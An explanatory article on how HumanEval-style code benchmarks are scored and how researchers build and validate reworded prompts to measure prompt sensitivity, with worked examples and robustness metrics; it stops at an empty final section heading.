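# Prompt Sensitivity in Code-Generation Benchmarks and the Validity of HumanEval-Style Scores

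## What a HumanEval-style test asks and how it is scored

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming problems for testing language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model receives each problem as text, called the prompt, and answers with a program, which evaluation software runs against tests. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, and several later ones extend it or copy its design. It presents each problem in a single wording. A model's results may change if the wording changes, even when the task stays the same, and this effect is called prompt sensitivity. A highly prompt-sensitive model's HumanEval score would depend partly on how the problems were worded.

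Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval along with Codex, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. HumanEval counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which call a function with known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The researchers chose this over the usual method, measuring how closely a program's text matched a reference solution, because two programs can do the same job with quite different text, and Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its right ones did. They wrote 164 new problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, because GitHub holds solutions to many published exercises and the model might already have seen them.

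### One problem from prompt to verdict

HumanEval/5 is a typical early problem. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, its entry has fields for an identifier, the prompt, the function name, a reference solution and the tests. The model receives only the prompt.

After a line that imports Python's `List` type, the prompt gives the function signature, the line of code that names a function and lists its inputs:

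`def intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int) -> List[int]:`

The signature shows that the function takes a list of whole numbers and another whole number, and returns a list of whole numbers. ("Delimeter" is the benchmark's own spelling.) The docstring, the plain-language description inside a Python function, comes below the signature and in HumanEval describes the task. Here the task is to insert the number `delimeter` between every two neighbouring elements of the list. Two examples follow, formatted as in an interactive Python session. Given an empty list and 4, the function should return an empty list; given `[1, 2, 3]` and 4, it should return `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`.

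There the prompt stops, and the model has to write the rest of the function. This would do:

```python
    result = []
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if i > 0:
            result.append(delimeter)
        result.append(n)
    return result
```

Three tests, which the prompt does not show, determine whether a program solves the problem. The first passes in an empty list and the separator 7, and the program should return an empty list. The second passes in `[5, 6, 3, 2]` and 8, and the program should return `[5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 8, 2]`; a program that also puts an 8 at the end fails. The third passes in `[2, 2, 2]` and 2, and the program should return five 2s. This catches a program that stops whenever it meets a number equal to the last one in the list. A program that fails any of the three tests gets no credit for the problem.

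The signature fixes the misspelled parameter name `delimeter`, so a model that corrected the spelling only in the body would refer to a variable that does not exist. Its program would crash on the second test, even though the error did not come from misreading the task.

Codex was a completion model, which means it continued from the beginning of a file. If nothing stopped it, it would finish `intersperse` and start on another function, so Chen and colleagues cut its output at the first new line that began with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the benchmark's evaluation software, therefore expects the completion without the prompt. The software runs the finished function against the tests and marks it as passed, failed or timed out. Because nobody had checked the code beforehand, Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program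 can do no damage.

Current models mostly answer in conversation, which adds two steps to the 2021 procedure. The evaluator has to put an instruction around the prompt, and software has to cut the code out of the reply, which is called answer extraction. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, for example, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) look first for a marked block of code in the reply and fall back on markers specific to each model. Both steps can affect a score even when the programming task is unchanged.

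### From verdicts to pass@k

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a right program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore scored models with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all tests of a problem. The evaluator generates *n* programs for the problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the number *c* that pass. Then

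$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* programs that contain no correct program. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that a randomly chosen set contains at least one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for one problem and 3 of them pass. For *k* = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the fraction of programs that passed. For *k* = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five programs out of ten, and 21 of them contain only failing programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

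The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds can be estimated directly from the success rate of 0.3 as 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives results that are too low on average. The 0.3 is itself only an estimate from ten tries, and because the formula is curved, errors in that estimate do not cancel out.

The score depends heavily on *k*. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each, while GPT-3 solved none and GPT-J, an open model, solved 11.4%. With 100 programs per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. The 70.2% figure is generous because a problem counts as solved if any of the 100 programs is correct, and a user without tests has no sure way to find the correct one.

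Recent studies often generate only one program per problem. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next piece of text, and so do Akli and colleagues. Pass@1 is then the share of problems solved, and each of the 164 problems is worth 0.61 percentage points. This method takes little compute and gives a score that is easy to read, but it doesn't show how reliably the model solves each problem. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports five attempts per problem on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with more tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of the problems at least once, but only 88.41% on all five attempts, so its results varied on 14 problems even though the prompt stayed the same. Anyone who changes a prompt and sees a pass turn into a fail has to account for this variation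 before attributing the failure to the new wording.

### How fixed the format is

HumanEval prompts vary in format, though people often speak of a single HumanEval format. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) documented the variation in *PromptResponse*, when they went through the prompts to convert them into other layouts. Every prompt has a signature and a description. All but four (97.6%) contain examples, 14.0% open with imports, 9.8% have a separate note and 3.7% end with a list of constraints. Four prompts supply a complete helper function for the solution to call. The imports are mainly in the first half of the dataset, and all the notes are in the second.

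The labels for examples also vary, and include "Examples:", "Example:", "For example:" and, once, "for examble". Some prompts show a function call, an arrow (written in many different ways) and the result; others imitate a Python session, as HumanEval/5 does, or explain the example in a sentence. Two prompts contain examples whose function calls don't match the signature, and one still has a note marked "FIX" to add more test cases. Type information also varies. HumanEval/5 specifies lists of integers, HumanEval/30 gives only `list`, and HumanEval/31, a primality test, gives no types.

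Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had already remarked in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that the number and formatting of HumanEval's examples were inconsistent, but they were less critical of this because professional programmers' docstrings are inconsistent too.

This variety protects the score only slightly against dependence on one form, because each problem appears in only one. If a model fails the prime-number problem, we can't tell from the score whether type information would have helped, because no second version of that problem exists. Differences in form are also confounded with differences in difficulty. Some features hardly vary, since every problem uses Python, asks for one function, and puts the task in a docstring under a signature.

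### MBPP, EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench

At about the same time, Austin and colleagues at Google built another benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Paid contributors with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 problems. Each prompt has a description, usually one sentence long, followed by three tests written as Python `assert` statements, which raise an error if a condition is false. The prompt gives no function signature, so the model has to infer the function's name and inputs from the tests. It is then scored on those same tests, whereas HumanEval keeps its tests out of the prompt.

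Some descriptions were poor. One asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle" without further detail, and other problems had odd signatures or tests that did not match the text. Austin and colleagues checked and edited a subset by hand, keeping 426 problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79%. The gain is large, but it does not reflect prompt sensitivity alone, because some edits changed what counted as a correct answer.

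HumanEval's tests were a different weakness. In HumanEval/34, the model must write a function that returns the unique elements of a list in sorted order. The problem's only test is the example in the docstring, so a function that ignored its input and returned that one answer would pass.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that automatically generates more tests for HumanEval. For each problem, they had ChatGPT propose about 30 inputs, including edge cases. EvalPlus then altered these inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about a thousand more. It ran the model's program and a reference solution on every input and compared the outputs. For 83 problems, Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions that exclude invalid inputs, so that a program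 would not fail for mishandling a case the task didn't cover. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original by their count.

They also had to rewrite the reference solutions after finding faults in 18 of the 164. The official solution for checking dates was missing a pair of brackets, so it rejected 31 December 1999, and none of HumanEval's own tests had exposed the error.

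Scores fell for almost every model. These are some of the 2023 results, in percent, with one program per problem under greedy decoding:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |

The order changed too. Phind-CodeLlama stood below ChatGPT on the original tests and above it on the stricter ones.

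HumanEval+ settles only one of the doubts about HumanEval. EvalPlus adds tests but largely keeps the prompts, so it catches wrong programs that used to pass. It can't show whether a model that wrote a correct program would have failed if the prompt had looked different. For example, a model might solve `intersperse` only because it has seen that name and that docstring together many times. Its program is correct, so it will pass however many tests are added. Liu and colleagues list vague descriptions as a separate fault of existing benchmarks, one that can make a capable model look incapable and that more tests do not fix.

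*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) departs further from HumanEval's design. It collects problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The version described in the paper has 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. Every problem has a release date, so an evaluator can limit the test to problems released after a model's training data ends. This guards against contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or solutions in the training data.

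LiveCodeBench prompts are also much fuller than HumanEval's. Akli and colleagues report that HumanEval's docstrings average 231 characters, while a LiveCodeBench problem has a full prose description, constraints giving the permitted range of each value, several sample inputs and outputs with explanations, and a specification of the input and output format. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of *n* distinct positive whole numbers in which no two members add up to *k*. The prompt states this rule and then gives sample cases, such as *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, for which the answer is 18. A reader who missed the word "positive" could probably infer it from the samples, but HumanEval prompts offer fewer chances to correct a misreading this way.

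### Where scores stand in 2026

On the original HumanEval, the stronger models solve nearly every problem. Akli and colleagues measured 96.3% for GPT-5-mini and 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, or 158 and 157 of the 164 problems. On LiveCodeBench, the same models reached 52.5% and 51.1%. Neither model is among the newest, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* places the more recent GPT-6 Astra first among OpenAI's models on HumanEval+. A benchmark with scores as high as HumanEval's is saturated, meaning that it "can no longer distinguish between models", as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) puts it.

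Some developers still publish scores on these benchmarks. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of coding models, includes results for HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+, the MBPP counterpart of HumanEval+. DeepSeek-V3.2, a comparison model in the report, scores 93.9% on HumanEval, 88.4% on HumanEval+, 93.4% on MBPP and 77.2% on MBPP+. The extra tests lower its MBPP score by about 16 points, so not all of these benchmarks are near their limit.

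The largest laboratories no longer use HumanEval for their headline results. After August 2024, the standard coding benchmark in their announcements was SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to resolve real issues in existing software projects. OpenAI dropped that test too, citing contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). HumanEval remains useful for research on prompts because its 164 short problems are easy to rewrite and run again.

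### Ability or familiarity

A model that scores 96.3% on a HumanEval-style test may be able to write short functions just as well when the prompt's wording, function name or layout changes. Or part of the score may reflect skill with one kind of prompt, a Python signature with a docstring and a couple of examples beneath it.

Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 GB of Python files, in which a signature, a docstring and a body often appear in the same order as in HumanEval. In the earliest HumanEval results, further training on correct standalone functions raised its score from 28.8% to 37.7%. That training may have improved Codex's programming ability or its fit to the test's format.

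Jain and colleagues later found that models fell into two groups, those that did well on both HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and those that did well only on HumanEval. The second group was mostly fine-tuned open models, which they suspected were overfitted to HumanEval. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm that the prompt's form caused the gap, because LiveCodeBench's contest problems are also harder, newer and longer. Separating ability from familiarity requires an experiment that changes only the prompt and keeps the task and tests the same.

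## Writing altered prompts that keep the task the same

A prompt variant is an altered version of a benchmark prompt that evaluators score with the same tests as the original. In a test of prompt sensitivity, the alteration must be meaning-preserving, which means that exactly the same programs are correct before and after it. A reworded description can read well but allow a program that the original ruled out, while the tests still check for the original task.

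To test a model on altered prompts, an evaluator chooses which part of the prompt to change and how to generate the new text, checks that the task is still the same, and runs the original tests on the model's programs. A mistake at any step can look like prompt sensitivity in the results.

### Choosing what to change

The prompt template is the fixed text and layout around each problem, such as an instruction to complete the function, section headers and markers for the answer. Since every problem shares it, one edit produces a new version of the whole benchmark. Descriptions and function names differ from problem to problem, so evaluators have to edit each of HumanEval's 164 problems separately, and any of those edits can introduce a mistake.

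Some studies also alter partial code, the beginning of a solution that the model has to finish. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, collected more than 30 kinds of change to docstrings, function names and code. For the code changes, they added the first half of each reference solution to the prompt and then edited it, for example by turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop or inserting a loop that never runs. Because half a solution makes a problem much easier, they used the score with unedited partial code as the baseline for these edits. The largest CodeGen model they tested solved 54.9% of HumanEval problems with the unedited partial code and 30.5% without it.

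It is best to leave the examples unchanged, because some HumanEval descriptions are so vague that a detail appears only in an example, and replacing that example could remove the detail. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) paraphrases only the description, on the grounds that any change to the examples changes the task. That is too strong as a general rule, since a new, correct example need not change which programs are correct.

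It also helps to change one part of the prompt at a time. In one set of variants, Akli and colleagues used vaguer words, renamed functions and parameters, and sometimes dropped type information, so any of these changes could have caused a lower score. To separate the effects, they made another set that kept the original function names.

### Generating the new text

Hand-written rules are the simplest way to alter prompts. Wang and colleagues adapted ten rules for docstrings from NL-Augmenter, a library for altering text. Some imitate typing errors, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters, and others change the tense or substitute synonyms. Rules take little computation and apply the same kind of change to every problem, but they ignore context. One MBPP problem asks for the words in a text "which are at least 4 characters long in a string". The synonym rule replaced "are" with "equal"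 and "string" with "chain", so the altered prompt hardly makes sense.

Rules can also damage pieces of code inside a description. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Create a list a[][]", which a character swap could turn into "Create a list [a][]". To prevent this, they parsed the prompt and the reference solution, collected the names of functions, variables and types, and kept those names unchanged.

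One of the ten rules is back-translation, in which software translates the description into German and back into English. It turned the same MBPP request into "find all words in a string at least 4 characters long". Back-translation rearranges a whole sentence, which word-level rules can't do, but the evaluator has little control over what changes. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023) compares back-translation with PEGASUS, a paraphrasing model, on 892 descriptions. Back-translation produced no real paraphrase for 100 of them.

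Many rules for altering prompts come from research on ordinary text, and they may imitate errors that programmers never make. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, gathered 25 kinds of change from earlier papers and their own experience, then asked practitioners which ones occur in real use. They counted 52 replies from people who had used language models to write code, and kept the 18 kinds for which "yes" was the most common answer. For instance, respondents rejected random character replacement ("func!ion"), which earlier robustness studies had used.

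Such a survey can show whether a kind of change is realistic, but not whether each altered prompt is. Synonym substitution was the most widely accepted change, with 96.2% of respondents saying that it happens in practice. But when software picked the synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words, only 21.3% of the resulting HumanEval prompts looked natural. In one prompt, "odd", as in odd numbers, became "queer".

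A language model can take context into account and rephrase whole passages. The request can be as loose as the one in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs*, "Can you paraphrase the following paragraph?", or contain strict rules. The prompt in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) requires the model to keep variable names, examples and constraints while varying the vocabulary and sentence structure. In *SPARK* (2026), Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues gave GPT-4o a one-line instruction for each of 14 kinds of change, such as putting a sentence into the passive or making the function's name misleading. They wanted the variants to get better code from models, not to test them, but the method is the same.

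Language models don't always follow such instructions. When GPT-4o was told to give `rgb_to_rgba` a misleading name, it chose `rgb_to_hsv`, which still describes a colour conversion. Paraphrasing also doesn't fix a problem that was already faulty. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite 427 MBPP tasks and found that six of them had bugs in the function or the tests. Evaluators should drop such problems from both the original and the altered set.

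### Editing a template as a tree

Template edits raise a difficulty of their own, because one part of a template often refers to another. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, dealt with this by first breaking each template down by hand into a syntax tree, a diagram of its parts and how they fit together. The tree has four kinds of node:

- text, such as instructions and blocks of code;
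- tags, the words in section headers, such as `ANS`;
- formats, the symbols around a tag, such as square brackets;
- delimiters, such as the line breaks between sections.

The five possible operations are paraphrasing a text, paraphrasing a tag, changing a tag's capitalisation, changing a format, and changing a delimiter. A program picks an operation at random, and GPT-4o supplies the details, such as the new wording of a tag. If the edited template passes the checks, it joins a pool from which the program draws templates for further edits. The process stops when the pool holds 100 templates, which differ from the original by about four or five operations on average.

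One of their templates comes from CRUXEval, a benchmark in which the model predicts what a short Python function will return. In simplified form, part of it reads:

```
Provide your answer in [ANS] and [/ANS] tags.

[ANS]
assert f(17) == 17
[/ANS]
```

Suppose that GPT-4o changes the tag from `ANS` to `RESULT`. This affects only the tag node, so the instruction no longer matches the example below it:

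```
Provide your answer in [ANS] and [/ANS] tags.

[RESULT]
assert f(17) == 17
[/RESULT]
```

If a model put its answer in the wrong tags here, it would be because the prompt contradicted itself. Pan and colleagues therefore listed in advance which nodes depend on each other. When an edit breaks such a link, the program sends GPT-4o a description of the inconsistency to repair, and the first line becomes "Provide your answer in [RESULT] and [/RESULT] tags." Answer extraction must also change, because software that still searches for `[ANS]` will miss correct answers in the new tags. Pan and colleagues adapted the benchmarks' extraction code, checked a sample of its output and fixed the few cases it had missed.

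The operations never add, remove or reorder sections, and they do not change the individual problems. Pan and colleagues excluded HumanEval and MBPP because the prompts in these benchmarks are so simple that there is little to edit. However, when evaluators give HumanEval problems to a conversational model, they add an instruction and answer markers, which form a small template that they could edit with the same operations.

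### Checking that the meaning survived

Suppose that 8% of the variants, or 13 of HumanEval's 164 problems, changed the task, and that a model solved all 13 in their original form but fails all of them now. Its score would fall by about 8 percentage points even if wording had no effect on its coding. A measured drop of that size could therefore come entirely from the evaluator's errors in writing the variants.

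Faulty variants affect results more when scoring is stricter. Wang and colleagues wrote five random variants of each prompt for most kinds of change, and counted a problem as solved only if the model passed on all five. If 8% of variants are faulty and faults occur independently, about 34% of problems (1 − 0.92⁵) have at least one faulty variant.

The most direct check is to have people compare each variant with its original. Three studies report how many variants kept their meaning by this standard:

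| Study | Generator | Variants checked | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* | PEGASUS | 892 | 74.7% |
| *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* | Back-translation | 892 | 77.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules and back-translation | 150 | 90% |
| Taherkhani and colleagues | GPT-4o with 14 instructions | 500 | 96.4% |

The texts and raters differed, so the table is only a rough guide to which generator is best. The back-translation figure also includes the 100 failed paraphrases. Without them, it rises to about 87%.

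An average can hide one kind of change that often alters the task. In Taherkhani and colleagues' sample, most kinds of change preserved the prompt's meaning in more than 95% of variants, but turning a statement into a question did so in only 79.6%. In some of these variants, GPT-4o replaced a clear instruction with a string of questions, which left the details up to the coding model. Because about a fifth of the question variants changed the meaning, even a 20-point drop in scores on them would be weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

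Human raters disagree too. Taherkhani and colleagues' three raters agreed on 88.9% of their judgements about meaning. Wang and colleagues had five people rate each pair as totally changed (0), slightly changed (0.5) or exactly preserved (1). The mean rating was 0.92, and for 90% of the pairs at least three of the five chose "exactly preserved". But agreement among the five was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the pairs in that 90% are debatable.

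Studies also use different standards for a valid variant. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), which is not about code, only 33% of ChatGPT's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's to switch a sentence between active and passive were valid, whereas Taherkhani and colleagues rated 96% or more of such changes as equivalent. Most of the errors in *Say It Another Way* were failures to carry out the instruction, and such a variant may still mean the same as the original, so the real gap is smaller. Chen, Li and colleagues report that 94.0% of their HumanEval variants were "effective", meaning that the software made the intended kind of change to the description, not that the change preserved its meaning.

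A prompt full of typing errors can describe exactly the same task, but results on it matter less if nobody would write such a prompt. Wang and colleagues' raters gave the original HumanEval prompts 0.92 out of 1 for naturalness and the altered ones 0.75, mainly because of the typing errors. Chen, Li and colleagues judged 86.6% of their HumanEval variants natural. They read every variant and rewrote the unnatural or ineffective ones by hand before using them in experiments.

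#### Embedding similarity

Reading every variant takes time, and many studies also use an automatic similarity score. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For texts of more than ten words, Pan and colleagues rejected any paraphrase whose similarity to the original was below 0.85. They also compared all the paraphrases with the originals by hand and kept them all.

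The length limit is sensible. With the same embedding model, Wang and colleagues found a similarity of 1.00 for docstrings with random capitals, but only 0.21 between `intersperse` and a version with a few letters capitalised, because a single word gives the model little context.

High similarity scores are a bigger problem, because a single word can change the task. Replacing "ascending" with "descending" leaves a description almost the same but requires a different program. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of prompts for grading tasks, reports a mean similarity of 0.93 between paraphrases. Human raters gave the same prompts an average of 76 out of 100 for whether they required the same task. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a mean similarity of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of the paraphrases are equivalent.

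Similarity is more useful for describing how far a variant is from its original. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) measure each variant's distance from the original, then test the variants from nearest to farthest until the model fails. They note that the outcome depends on the distance measure used.

#### A second model as judge

A language model can also read both versions and judge whether they match. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) instructs its judge to check whether two questions are interchangeable, with the same assumptions and no constraints added or removed. For code, an evaluator can ask a more exact question, which is whether one description allows any program that the other forbids.

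Akli and colleagues generated their variants with GPT-5-mini and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B judge them, since a model from another family is less likely to overlook the same errors as the generator. The judge rated 99% to 100% of the reworded and reformatted variants as following the rules for their type, and 96% to 99% as reading naturally. Three researchers checked 100 variants and agreed with the judge on 97% of the decisions about rules and 86% of those about naturalness.

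The 97% agreement with people is limited evidence that the judge can catch faulty variants. The judge rated nearly all the variants as good, and on such a sample a judge that always answered "yes" would also agree with people most of the time. Evaluators can test the judge by planting faulty variants and counting how many it catches. The rules for writing variants were also loose, because they allowed "sort" to become "arrange", and a list can be arranged in many ways without being sorted.

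On HumanEval, one kind of change produces at most 164 variants, few enough for people to read them all. Automatic checks are more useful for discarding bad candidates before that review. Generating several candidates for each input helps. In *Say It Another Way*, only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym substitutions were valid, but 98% of the inputs had at least one valid version.

### Three versions of HumanEval/5

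Akli and colleagues use HumanEval/5, the `intersperse` problem, to illustrate their prompt changes. The key phrase in its docstring is "between every two consecutive elements".

A paraphrase could ask the model to put the number `delimeter` between each pair of neighbouring elements of the list `numbers`. This keeps the task the same, because exactly the same programs are correct. Similar wording, such as "put the number after each element", would change the task, because it calls for an extra number at the end of the list, which the tests reject.

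Renaming only the function, to `place_between`, keeps the task the same. The examples have to use the new name too, or they will call a function that the prompt doesn't define. Akli and colleagues go further and use the signature `place_between(items, filler)`, which has no types. Strictly speaking, this widens the task, because the description no longer restricts the list to whole numbers, but the tests use only whole numbers and accept the same programs as before.

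The third version deletes the phrase and asks the model only to insert the number into the list. The examples remain, and many readers would guess the rule from the one that turns `[1, 2, 3]` and 4 into `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`. But a program that inserts the number only after the first and second elements also fits the shortened description and both examples. It fails the hidden test with `[5, 6, 3, 2]` and 8 because it returns `[5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 2]`, without the 8 between 3 and 2. The original description ruled this program out. The deletion therefore leaves the task under-specified, because the tests still enforce a requirement that the prompt no longer states. Such variants are useful for studying how models handle missing information, but a lower score on them is not evidence of sensitivity to wording alone.

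### Tests for a renamed function

The inputs and expected outputs in the tests must stay the same for every variant. A renamed function does, however, need a change in how the tests call it. HumanEval's tests refer to the model's function by the neutral name `candidate`, and the evaluation software adds a last line that passes in the real function:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([], 7) == []
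    assert candidate([5, 6, 3, 2], 8) == [5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 8, 2]
    assert candidate([2, 2, 2], 2) == [2, 2, 2, 2, 2]

check(intersperse)
```

For the renamed version, the last line has to be `check(place_between)`. Otherwise Python stops with an error because `intersperse` is not defined, and every correct program fails. The evaluator can change the function name stored with the problem or add the line `intersperse = place_between` before the call. Renaming the parameters requires no change to these tests, because they pass the values by position. In MBPP, the tests are part of the prompt and call the function by name, so the new name must appear in both the prompt and the tests.

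OpenAI's software joins the stored prompt to the model's completion before running the program. If the stored prompt is still the original, a completion that uses `items` and `filler` ends up under a signature that defines `numbers` and `delimeter`, and the program crashes. The altered prompt therefore has to replace the original in the evaluation data as well as in the text the model receives.

Taherkhani and colleagues solved the naming problem by renaming functions and variables in the generated code to match the tests. Their software also inserted missing imports. In a sensitivity experiment, the programs written from the original prompts would need the same repairs, or the variants would have an unfair advantage.

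Evaluators can catch most of these errors before they test any model by applying the same renaming to the reference solutions and running them through the altered set-up. If a solution that passed before now fails, the mistake is in the renaming.

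## Scoring a model across many prompts

After a model has answered the original prompts and the variants, the evaluator has a table of passes and failures, with a row for each problem and a column for each version of the prompt. They can turn this table into a score in many ways, and a model can look steady by one score and fragile by another. Some scores also change with the number of variants or with randomness in the model's answers, even when the wording has no effect.

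### One table, seven measures

The results below are invented. In this example, a model uses greedy decoding to write one program per prompt for ten problems, each in its original form and in three variants.

| Problem | Original | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
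| 7 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 8 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 9 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| **Score** | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

An evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over variants | How well does the model do on a typical rewording? | 70% |
| Spread over variants | How far apart are the best and worst wordings? | 20 points |
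| Worst-case pass rate | How many problems does the model solve in every version, including the original? | 40% |
| Robust Pass | How many does it solve in all the altered versions? | 50% |
| Robust Drop | How far is Robust Pass below the original score, as a share of that score? | 28.6% |
| Robust Relative | For how many problems can rewording change the original result? | 50% |
| Flips | How many problems does one variant lose, and how many does it gain? | A: 2 lost, 1 gained; B: 1 lost, 2 gained; C: 1 lost, 1 gained |

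Half of the problems flip under at least one variant, meaning that their result changes from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The mean score over the variants equals the original score, so it doesn't show this effect of wording. Variant C also has the same score as the original because it has one flip in each direction, and the two cancel out.

Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative come from *ReCode*, where Wang and colleagues defined them for any number of variants, *s*, and any number of programs per prompt, *n*. To compute Robust Pass, the evaluator treats the programs as *n* rounds, each with one program for every variant, and counts the rounds in which all *s* programs pass. This count, *rc*, then takes the place of the number of correct programs in the pass@k formula:

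$$\text{Robust Pass}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-rc}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$$\text{Robust Drop}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{Robust Pass}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

With one program per prompt, Robust Relative is

$$\text{Robust Relative}_s@1 = \frac{L + G}{N}$$

where *L* is the number of problems that pass in the original version but fail in at least one variant, *G* is the number that fail in the original but pass in at least one variant, and *N* is the number of problems. In the example, *L* is 3 (problems 5, 6 and 7) and *G* is 2 (problems 8 and 9). For several programs per prompt, Wang and colleagues apply the pass@k formula to the losses and the gains separately and add the results.

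Robust Pass leaves out the original prompt, so it counts problem 8 as solved even though the model fails that prompt. This also lowers Robust Drop. The model originally solved seven problems and fails at least one variant for three of them (43%), but problem 8 offsets one of those three in Robust Drop.

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement between pairs of prompts. If a model solves a problem with 11 of 12 prompts, it passes with one prompt and fails with the other in 11 of the 66 pairs, which gives a sensitivity of 0.17. The PromptSensiScore is the average sensitivity over all problems. For the invented table, the score is 0.27, counting the original prompt as one of the four.

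On HumanEval, with 12 handwritten prompts, Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more sensitive to the prompt than Llama3-70B-Instruct (a PromptSensiScore of 0.15 against 0.07), even though it solved more problems on average (79.8% against 70.8%). Part of the difference in sensitivity comes from the hard problems, which Llama tended to fail whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them with some prompts and not with others. A low sensitivity score can therefore result from consistent failure, so it is best read alongside the average score.

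*POSIX*, an index by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), measures how much the probability of a model's response to one prompt changes when the response follows another version of that prompt. It ignores whether the response is correct, and it can rise even when the responses to both versions are identical. For code, it would also register a switch from one correct program to another, which matters little to someone who wants to know whether a HumanEval score would change.

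### More variants, lower worst case

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of passing each variant of a problem, and its failures are independent. With five variants per problem, it will pass all of them on about 86% of problems. That figure falls to 74% with ten variants and 22% with fifty (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22), because each added variant is another chance to fail, even though the model's chance of passing any one variant is still 97%.

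Independent failures across variants are an extreme case. If the same 3% of problems failed under every variant and the rest always passed, the worst-case pass rate would stay at 97% no matter how many variants the evaluator added. Real results fall between these extremes, so two worst-case pass rates are comparable only if they use the same number of variants.

Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the number of variants for one CodeGen model from one to ten. Robust Drop kept growing, especially for changes to docstrings and code syntax, where random edits can differ most. They recommended five variants as a compromise, because the amount of testing grows in proportion to the number. Their summary scores counted a problem as solved only if the model passed every variant of every kind of change in a category. With five variants of each kind, a model could have to pass up to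 50 variants per problem for docstrings, which had ten kinds of change, but only up to 30 for function names, which had six. This difference may account for some of the larger drop they report for docstrings.

Randomness in the model's answers also lowers worst-case scores. A model that passes every problem 90% of the time, whatever the wording, isn't prompt-sensitive, but with five variants its Robust Pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and its Robust Drop is 34%. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results to avoid this. An evaluator who uses random sampling can instead run the unchanged prompt five times, score those runs as if they were five variants, and use the result as a baseline.

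### Separating a prompt effect from noise

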